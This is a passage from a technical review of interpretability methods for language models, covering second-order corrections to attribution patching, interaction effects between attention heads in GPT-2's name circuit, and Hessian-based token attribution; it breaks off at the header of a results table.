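The neuron's own curvature, $f''$, appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by $g'$, the slope of the rest of the network. Because $g'$ can vary in size and sign, two neurons with the same $f''$ can have very different errors. The other term comes from the curvature of the rest of the network, which $f''$ does not measure.

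Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the downstream network rather than the patched neuron. The low correlation between $f''$ and the error does not establish this, because it would also be low if the last term dominated, as long as $g'$ varied enough. Another of their results suggests that the neuron's own function matters a great deal. On Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35% for patches made just before the activation function but 4% for patches made just after it. The two patches have the same true effect and pass through the same downstream network, so they differ only in whether the linear approximation has to cover the activation function. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the activation function for this reason.

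The HVP includes both terms, so it works wherever the curvature comes from. For patches before the activation function, it cut the median error on Pythia-410M from 35% to 12%. For patches after the activation function, there was little quadratic error to remove, and the median error fell only from 4.3% to 4.0%.

### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang's main measure is the average absolute error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects on each task, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows results on three kinds of prompt: sentences like the one about John and Mary, sentences that the model should complete with a later year (such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"), and factual statements. The last column shows integrated gradients, an older method that averages the slope at several points along the patch and multiplies the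 average by $\delta$.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
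| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

The correction works best on the name task, where five steps remove about 80% of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a quadratic approximation is poor, and one step overshoots and doubles the error. With five steps, the error is only slightly lower than with attribution patching.

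In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. One HVP step raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 had correctly indicated that the original estimate was suspect. Such cases are the exception, and the correction barely changed the overall ranking of GPT-2's 144 heads. It mainly helps with components near the cutoff, and it raised the share of the true top ten that the ranking found from 80% to 90%.

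Zhang and Wang also report that one HVP step cuts the error for attention heads by 72–90%. These figures are medians over all heads, including the many with little effect on the answer. In a comparison on Pythia-410M, the median error was only 4.4% before correction. One HVP step lowered it to 1.0%, AtP\* to 2.9%, and *GIM* (2025), a method that changes the gradient of the softmax, to 2.6%. But on factual prompts, one HVP step reduced the error for the same model's five most important heads only from 69% to 66%.

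The correction works better when the components are sparse autoencoder features. In two layers of GPT-2, one HVP step removed 81–86% of the average error. But attribution patching needed little correction there, since its estimates already had a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects.

### An error that more steps do not remove

On factual prompts, errors of 32–64% remain after five HVP steps. Integrated gradients has almost the same errors, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. For a smooth function, the average slope along the whole path times $\delta$ is exactly the effect of the patch, so the error of integrated gradients should approach zero as the number of points grows. Zhang and Wang make this argument in an appendix and treat the method as the upper limit on accuracy.

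On Pythia-410M's name task, adding points did not help either. The error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. The HVP's error has a similar floor. If it shrank with the square of the number of steps, five steps would cut it from 47% to about 2%, but they cut it only to 18%.

Zhang and Wang do not explain this floor in the paper or its appendices. Large patches alone can't be the reason, because averaging slopes along the path is meant to handle them. The score might change sharply between the sampled points, or rounding errors might accumulate. The gradients and the reference experiment might also measure slightly different interventions. This last explanation is plausible because two different methods agree closely, and both could be converging on the same value while the reference measures something else. If so, the factual rows of the table overstate the error that curvature causes,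 and they are weak evidence of how well the Hessian can correct it.

### Deciding which estimates to check

Zhang and Wang propose estimating every component with attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only these. They tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. The probability that a bad estimate had a higher score than a good one (the AUROC) was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. At the recommended threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the bad estimates, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

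These numbers imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, as were about 3% of the estimates the score did not flag. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound, but nearly two-thirds of high scores are false alarms. The score does much better on components with larger patches. When Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by patch size, the AUROC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest. Patch size is known in advance, so researchers could limit the score to cases where it works.

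Choosing a threshold is harder. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything, with 28% of the computation. But in another experiment, on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 selected 7% of components instead of 40%, and correcting those lowered the median error by only 10%.

### Exact patching can cost less than the correction

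A researcher can also patch a flagged component directly and measure the effect. This takes one forward pass, whereas a Hessian-vector product for a single component takes one forward pass and two backward passes. A correction is therefore worth using only if it handles all components at once, as attribution patching does.

Zhang and Wang multiply the Hessian once by the changes to all components together, so each component's correction also includes its interactions with all the others. Their formula for a single patch leaves out these interactions.

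A bigger problem with integrated gradients is that, in a network, each component needs its own runs with its activation moved partway. In the cubic example, a single slope taken halfway along the patch, at $a = 1.5$, gives 6.75, which matches the two-step HVP with one backward pass instead of four. For a network the size of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang estimate that ten points for each of the 1,024 heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task, which they call infeasible. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, as Nanda assumes, this is 30 times the compute needed to patch every head exactly. Exact patching would then take about 20 GPU-hours. The one-step HVP took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models, so at this scale it may save little compute over exact patching.

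Later measurements support this. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) timed several methods on the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the results for the name task, with error as a share of the total true effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One HVP step for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
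| Five HVP steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP, 256 exact measurements | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with five Hessian-vector product (HVP) steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. In another test, on attention heads, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact measurements. The errors are less informative than the running times, because attribution patching was already off by only 1.5% and the HVP had little to correct.

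The experiment also suggests that the unexplained floor comes from something specific to the earlier experiments. Integrated gradients gave the same error with four points as with eight, and came close to the result of exact patching, as the theory predicts. The comparison is indirect, because this experiment used neurons rather than heads.

### Learning from a sample of exact measurements

Guided-AP, which has the lowest error of any method short of patching every neuron, corrects the estimates with exact measurements instead of second derivatives. Each measurement shows how far off the corresponding estimate was, and Zhang and colleagues found that the errors in a layer are often in the same direction. They divide the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates, measure eight from each group, and add the median of these 64 errors to every unmeasured estimate. They use the other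 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest remaining estimates.

The median matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median of 0.02 would suit most neurons, but the mean of 0.096 would overcorrect nearly all of them. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 largest estimates instead, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings.

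On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's error was 17–26% lower than the error from using the same amount of time to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer, it was 14–18% lower. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so Guided-AP mostly improves the accuracy of the estimates and hardly changes which neurons a researcher would single out.

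A second version of the correction uses errors measured on other prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 effects of attention heads on 50 prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. For factual prompts, this cut the error of the averages by 75–79% in two Qwen models without any measurements on the new prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. They had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical. Even where the correction helps, they project that it saves computation overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

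In this approach, the Hessian can still show which heads need exact measurement. Zhang and colleagues multiply each component's change by a random +1 or −1, then compute one Hessian-vector product for all components. The interactions between components then have random signs and average out over repeated draws, while each component's own curvature remains. The estimates are noisy because the interactions are large, typically 77 times a head's own curvature among all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, but averaging over many prompts reduces the noise.

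In projections for 10,000 prompts, using these estimates to choose 128 heads per prompt lowered the error by 12–35% in all six combinations of model and task, compared with using the same compute on the heads with the largest first-order estimates. With 16 heads per prompt, the change in error ranged from a 17% decrease to a 39% increase.

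## Interaction effects between parts of a model

Even an exact patch doesn't establish how much a component matters, because the component's effect can depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, separate this interaction from the component's own effect and find that the interaction is often larger in one well-studied circuit.

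### Noising and denoising

A researcher with a clean and a corrupted prompt can patch in either of two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call denoising and noising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, as in the first section's John and Mary example, to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary.

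Noising, which patches corrupted activations into a clean run, and denoising, which does the reverse, can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds both components, because corrupting either one breaks the completion. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves the neuron without "Peace" in its input.

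Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to logic gates. Only noising finds the two parts of an AND gate, where the output needs both, and only denoising finds the two parts of an OR gate, where either is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER, in which the parts' contributions sum and both noising and denoising find them.

### Four forward passes

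Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine the two directions. They set the component to its clean or corrupted value, and independently do the same for everything that bypasses it. This gives four combinations, each requiring one forward pass. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. Later layers receive the sum of the component's output and its bypass. In the table, $Y$ is the output score, with the first subscript giving the state of the component and the second the state of the bypass (1 for clean, 0 for corrupted).

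| Forward pass | Score | Output needs both | Output needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | $Y_{11}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Noising | $Y_{01}$ | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising | $Y_{10}$ | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | $Y_{00}$ | 0 | 0 |

The patching effect is what noising measures, $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$. The pure effect is what denoising measures, $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$. The interaction is the difference between them:

$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

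When the output needs both parts, the patching effect is 1, the pure effect is 0 and the interaction is +1. When either part alone is enough, the patching effect is 0, the pure effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. Noising therefore measures the pure effect plus the interaction, so it exaggerates a component's effect when the interaction is positive and hides it when the interaction is negative.

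The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how a cause acts through intermediate steps. In that field, the patching effect is called the natural indirect effect. The word "pure" can be misleading, because denoising also measures the component in one context, the corrupted one. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" swaps the two effects and reverses their signs, but leaves the interaction unchanged.

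Whether parts of a model interact can also depend on the choice of output score. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that process images and text, using questions where the picture contradicts what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating (switching off) a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers, and for 85.5% of these, ablating any one head alone was not enough to change the answer. Redundancy among the heads could explain this, but so could contributions that simply add up. If an answer leads by 3 logits and three heads contribute 1.2 each to that lead, the answer survives the loss of any one head but not of all three. These heads interact if the score is which answer wins, but not if it is the size of the lead.

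### One Hessian, two kinds of term

Interaction is a form of downstream curvature. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the same difference for its bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four passes. The formula is exact for any smooth score. The interaction is zero if either difference is zero, or if the score responds to the two changes additively. Its size is at most the product of the lengths of $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ and the largest curvature on the parallelogram, so more distant prompts leave room for larger interactions.

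The HVP correction for a single component, $\tfrac12\,\delta_M^{\top} H\, \delta_M$, uses the same kind of second derivatives as the interaction, but it includes the component's change twice and omits the bypass's change. It therefore measures how the slope changes as the component moves, rather than how the component's effect changes as everything else moves.

Suppose the score is the square of $m + b$, where $m$ comes from the component and $b$ from its bypass, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The score is 4 when both are clean, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, so the patching effect is 3, the pure effect is 1 and the interaction is 2. For noising, attribution patching predicts a drop of 4, and the HVP correction brings it to exactly 3, but two-thirds of that corrected estimate is interaction.

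A component can also interact with others without having any curvature of its own. The AND gate is the product $m \cdot b$, which is linear in $m$ for any fixed $b$. Attribution patching is then exact and its reliability score is zero, even though the whole patching effect comes from the interaction. A good reliability score is therefore not evidence that a component acts independently.

Zhang and Wang consider interactions only for patches to several components at once. They note that such patches add terms linking pairs of components, and that these terms do not affect the ranking of components patched one at a time. This is true as long as the rest of the model stays in the same state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much the ranking can change when that state changes.

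### How much the two rankings disagree

For subject-verb agreement, the rank correlation between patching effects and pure effects was 0.996, so the choice of direction hardly matters. For the name task with a distant corrupted prompt, it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it fell as low as 0.15. When the correlation is that low, which components appear important depends as much on the direction of patching as on the model.

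Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested 129 programs that Tracr had compiled into transformers, and found negligible interaction in 99 of them. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't automatically produce large interactions. But compiled weights may be unusually tidy because they never went through training, which could have added backups. The result is thus only weak evidence of how common interactions are in language models.

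### Heads that noising or denoising misses

The name circuit in GPT-2 Small is the best place to check what interactions mean. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In the sentence about John and Mary, early heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) then turn the attention of three name mover heads away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers make the correct name less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads hedge against confident mistakes.

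Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table shows a selection of heads, with effects in logits and ranks out of 144. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Patching effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
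| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Repetition detector | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising underestimates the importance of the heads that write the answer. L9H6 copies the correct name, but removing it from the intact model slightly improves performance, so it ranks third from the bottom. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports, using a different method, that L9H6 worsened the prediction in its least favourable context.

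Denoising misses most of the heads earlier in the chain. Noising ranks all nine heads that help detect the repetition among the top 26, while denoising leaves out eight of them. Restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run has almost no effect, because the later heads it works through still have corrupted inputs.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They used the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the removal. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, and noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. A search that patches one head at a time and keeps only the highest-ranked heads would miss most of this redundancy.

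To find out which heads compensate for which, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated them in pairs and groups. The loss from ablating A and B together is

$$\text{loss}(A, B) = \text{loss}(A) + \text{loss}(B) + x(A, B)$$

where $x$ is the cross-interaction, the amount by which each part matters more once the other is gone. Redundancy makes $x$ positive, whereas it makes a single component's interaction negative.

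Only some of the backup heads responded to the removal of the name movers. Three of the four that resemble name movers, including L10H10, had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were there. They could still qualify as backups because Wang and colleagues selected heads by their effect after the removal, not by how much it had grown. Among the other backup heads, L10H2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switched from hurting the correct answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). The negative name mover L10H7 changed more than any of the eight backups, from −1.25 to +0.27, so some of the apparent backup comes from a head that stops working against the correct answer.

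Similar compensation occurs outside this circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall causes another layer to increase its effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this made up for about 70% of the loss, so the original layer's contribution was still detectable but looked much less important than it was. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar, imperfect compensation for many individual heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, measured on a million tokens of ordinary text.

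It is unclear why models do this. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout as a cause, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* calls the behaviour surprising because it protects against a kind of damage that never occurs when a model is in use.

Redundancy also affects MLP layers. On the task of completing a sentence with a later year, ablating MLP 1 in GPT-2 Small lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Earlier work had described the first four MLPs mostly as a chain, in which each relies on those before it. In a pure chain, ablating two MLPs together would lower the score by less than the sum, as it did for MLP 0 paired with each of the other three.

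### Why ablating every head can do less damage

In the name task, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the larger ablation lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the gap. With the circuit intact, they help a little, and ablating them costs 1.44. With the circuit ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the score by 1.08. The difference between these two effects is a cross-interaction of −2.52, and the three terms add up to the total:

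$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68$$

The small discrepancy is due to rounding. The result is less strange given the starting logit difference, which Wang and colleagues measured at an average of 3.56 on prompts from the same generator. If the new prompts start near that value, ablating every head leaves the model with almost no preference, as expected when no head carries information about the real names. Under the same assumption, ablating only the circuit leaves the model preferring the wrong name by about 1.2 logits.

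Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating it and treating a large drop in performance as evidence that the circuit performs the task. Here, part of the drop comes from the remaining heads responding to a combination of activations that no natural prompt produces.

### Softmax redistribution and GIM

Attention itself can cause interactions, through an effect that Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose a head gives three positions the attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If a researcher ablates the first position's attention score (the input to the softmax), the softmax moves that position's weight to the second position. The output is still 1 because both positions have the same value.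 It falls to 0 only if the researcher ablates both scores. The head acts like an OR gate, so patching one score at a time makes both look irrelevant.

Gradients have the same blind spot. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the score is

$$s_j \sum_{k} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The terms for positions with similar values cancel because their slopes are similar, and the terms for positions with different values are tiny because those positions have little weight. Attribution patching then underestimates every earlier component that helps set these scores. Edin and colleagues counted an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

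A method called GIM changes the backward pass in three ways. One change recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights. If the weights in the example were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the slope for the first score would be about 0.005. A temperature of 2 changes the weights to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, and raises the slope to about 0.03, ignoring a constant factor. Another change treats the normalisation factor as a constant, as Nanda had suggested.

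The third change halves the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied together. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to zero reduces the product to zero. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360, because it includes the full effect through the query and again through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct drop here, but Edin and colleagues call it an oversimplification for components that affect the query and the key unequally.

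On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM scored 2.13 on average, against 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching on the connections between components. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, GIM was about as good as the best earlier gradient methods. The softmax fix may not be the main reason for the gain. In tests that scored input words, Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time. Removing the temperature usually made little difference, but removing the halving often made the scores much worse.

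Zhang and Wang found that GIM was less accurate than attribution patching on the most important heads in 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible, because Zhang and Wang judged each estimate against the effect of patching one head, whereas GIM estimates the effect of changing all the interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that every interacting score changes, which will be wrong for some inputs.

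### The cost of measuring every pair

Measuring how a single component interacts with the rest of the model takes few runs. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component, so each head needs only one noising and one denoising run, or 288 patched runs for all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small on one pair of prompts. Finding out which components interact with each other takes many more. The circuit's 26 heads form 325 pairs, all 144 heads form 10,296, and a layer of 14,336 neurons forms more than 100 million. Larger groups can also have interactions that no pair shows, and testing every subset of just 26 heads would take about 67 million runs.

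The Hessian can be used to estimate interactions without ablating every pair of components. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that when two connections feed the same component, their interaction is approximately the product of one change, the Hessian at the clean input and the other change. One Hessian-vector product (HVP) per component is enough to measure all such terms, because multiplying the Hessian by one component's change gives the terms linking it to all the others. GPT-2 Small therefore needs 144 HVPs instead of 10,296 paired ablations. Zhang and Wang overestimate the number of HVPs needed, which they say grows with the square of the number of components. The Hessian approximation is local, so it can fail for large changes, where interactions tend to be largest.

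Even a complete list of pairwise interactions could mislead if it gives only averages, because a pair's interaction can depend on the other inputs. Aghilar and colleagues give the example of an output that is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are 1. The interaction between the first two inputs is −2 if the third is 0 and +2 if it is 1. Every pair's interaction averages to zero over both cases, although the output depends on all three inputs. They therefore report redundancy and synergy separately, using the strongest interaction of each kind in any context. They could check every combination for ten heads of the name circuit, but the method has to sample for larger sets.

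### Interaction as a diagnostic

One response to interactions is to design experiments that avoid them. Denoising excludes the interaction term but misses the heads that detect repetition. Using a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one makes the interactions much smaller, and the two rankings then nearly agree. But noising with the closer prompt leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with the more distant prompt. These heads detect a repeated name, so they show up only when the corrupted prompt removes the repetition. Grouping components doesn't avoid interactions either, because groups also interact, as the circuit and the remaining 118 heads do.

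Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that interaction should be reported as a diagnostic rather than eliminated. A large value indicates that a claim about a component depends on the choice of prompts, and that a ranking of single components may miss mechanisms. In the name circuit, the sign is also informative, since name movers have negative interactions, while repetition detectors have positive ones and almost no pure effect.

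The sign of an interaction does not identify the mechanism. The negative name movers also have positive interactions, but they relate to the S-inhibition heads in the opposite way from the repetition detectors. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these patterns because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating them in groups. They warn that other models and tasks may not divide into such distinct parts.

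A head with a small interaction can still depend strongly on other heads. L11H2 has the smallest interaction in the circuit, 0.002, because its effect is nearly the same whether everything else is clean or corrupted. But when only the name movers are missing, its effect changes by 0.60 and reverses sign. Comparing noising with denoising would have missed this dependence, which showed up only in a group ablation.

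## Second-order attribution to input words

Interactions also matter when we ask which words in a prompt led to an output. Token attribution methods give each input token a score for its contribution to a prediction. Most are first-order, so they have no separate score for the interaction between two words.

### Why single-word scores miss combinations

Suppose the output is $f(x, y) = xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are each 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. When both words are absent, both slopes are zero, because adding either word alone does nothing. A first-order estimate from that point therefore gives both words a score of zero, although together they raise the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along the path from the empty prompt to the full one, gives each word ½, so the scores correctly add up to 1. But two words that each added ½ independently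 would get the same scores.

Attributing the score of "not good" to its two words raises a similar problem. Suppose a sentiment model gives "good" a score of 1, "not" a score of 0 and "not good" a score of −1. If $n$ and $g$ mark the presence of the two words, the score is $g - 2ng$. Integrated gradients assigns −1 to "not" and 0 to "good". It gives the same attributions for a cruder model, $-n$, which treats "not" as a negative word and ignores the word that follows. The cruder model would also rate "not bad" as negative, which can't be seen from the attributions for "not good".

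### Splitting a score into pairs

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients to pairs. The score that integrated gradients gives to word $i$ is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to that score and find how much word $j$ contributed to it. They call the method Integrated Hessians. For two different words, the result is

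$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is a baseline such as the empty prompt. The scores for all pairs, including each word paired with itself, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The scores involving word $i$ as the first member add up to its integrated-gradients score. What remains of that score after subtracting the interactions is $\Gamma_{ii}$, which Janizek and colleagues call the main effect. The table applies this to the two sentiment models.

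| Score for "not good" | Negation: $g - 2ng$ | Negative word: $-n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, "not" | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, "good" | 0 | 0 |
| Main effect of "not" | −½ | −1 |
| Main effect of "good" | ½ | 0 |
| Interaction, both orders combined | −1 | 0 |

The pair scores distinguish the two models, but their sizes can be misleading. For $xy$, each word gets a main effect of ¼, although neither does anything alone. Only half of the output counts as interaction, whereas the four-pass comparison that Vaidyanathan and colleagues use for heads would assign all of it to the interaction. The pair scores also absorb interactions among more than two words. For $xyz$, all nine scores are 1/9, so a reader can't tell from the table that the output requires all three words.

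Integrated Hessians starts from single-word scores that already add up to the right total and divides them further, leaving the scores themselves unchanged. It therefore doesn't correct an inaccurate estimate the way the Hessian correction to attribution patching does.

A Hessian computed only at the input can miss interactions. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on exclusive-or, where the output is high if exactly one of two inputs is on. The network's output is flat around all four input combinations, so the Hessian there is zero, but integrating the Hessian along the path from a baseline to the input recovers the negative interaction. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, without retraining the network.

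In a test on simulated data with known interactions between ten inputs, Integrated Hessians found the largest interactions sooner than the alternatives, except for a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory. With 500 inputs, however, the sampled index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours to compute for 1,000 examples. The test is good evidence that Integrated Hessians can find interacting pairs, though ten independent numbers are much easier to handle than a paragraph of text.

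### Searching for larger combinations

A text of 1,000 words contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples of words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the important combinations by masking many subsets of the input and observing the output. They assume that only a few combinations matter, which lets them design the masks like an error-correcting code, so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the combination responsible. For 100 inputs and combinations of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model, even though there are about 75 million sets of exactly five.

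Attributions are judged by how well they predict the model's output for new random masks. In the "not good" example, the four possible masked versions score 0, 1, 0 and −1, and the best sum of single-word scores explains half of the variance in these outputs. Adding one term for the pair explains all of it. On long movie reviews and question-answering texts, SPEX predicted outputs up to 20% better than single-word methods.

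*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using a regularity in the interactions. When a combination was among the most important, so were more than 80% of the smaller combinations made by dropping one of its members. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so the method fitted trees to the outputs for masked inputs and extracted the interactions from the trees. Its predictions were 15–25% better than those of a purely additive model.

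These gains show that additive scores miss part of the model's response to masking. They are weaker evidence about how the model processes intact text, because both fitting and testing use texts with many words missing. Another check compares the interactions with human annotations instead of masked outputs. In a question with 128 sentences of context, the top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary.

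### HETA and its Hessian term

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives for another purpose, to improve the single score that each token gets. For a given predicted token, the score of an earlier token $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

- **Attention gate, $M_i$.** This follows attention through the layers from token $i$ to the position of the prediction, and takes into account the size of the vectors that attention moves. The gates of all tokens add up to 1.
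- **Hessian sensitivity, $S_i$.** This measures the curvature of the predicted token's log-probability as a function of token $i$'s embedding, the vector that represents it at the input.
- **Masking effect, $I_i$.** This measures how far the distribution over next tokens shifts when token $i$ is masked, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Pramanik and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. To estimate $S_i$, they fill token $i$'s part of a vector with random +1s and −1s and put zeros elsewhere. They multiply the Hessian by this vector, add up the absolute values in token $i$'s part of the result, and average this sum over several random draws. Their default version uses a rank-64 approximation of the Hessian within overlapping 512-token windows to save computation.

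This procedure never uses the Hessian entries that link two different tokens. For $f = xy$, the second derivative with respect to either input alone is zero, so both words get a Hessian sensitivity of zero. Pramanik and colleagues describe this sensitivity as capturing interactions, and the definition in their theoretical appendix includes the linking entries, but the formula they use to compute it omits them. The masking effect can reflect interactions because it measures what a word contributes while all the others are present, but it doesn't identify the other words involved. None of the three parts indicates whether a word made the prediction more or less likely.

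The experiments compare HETA with nine other attribution methods, none of which scores interactions, on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Three datasets test long-range associations, explanations of characters' motives, and biographies. A fourth puts an irrelevant story before a science passage that contains the answer to a question. HETA came first on every dataset. One ablation removes its parts one at a time. The table shows averages over the four models. The first column gives how often a method's top five tokens included part of the answer's evidence after an intervention on the activations. The second rates the method's ranking by deleting words in that order, and the third measures overlap with labelled evidence.

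| Method | Evidence in top five | Deletion score | Overlap (F1) |
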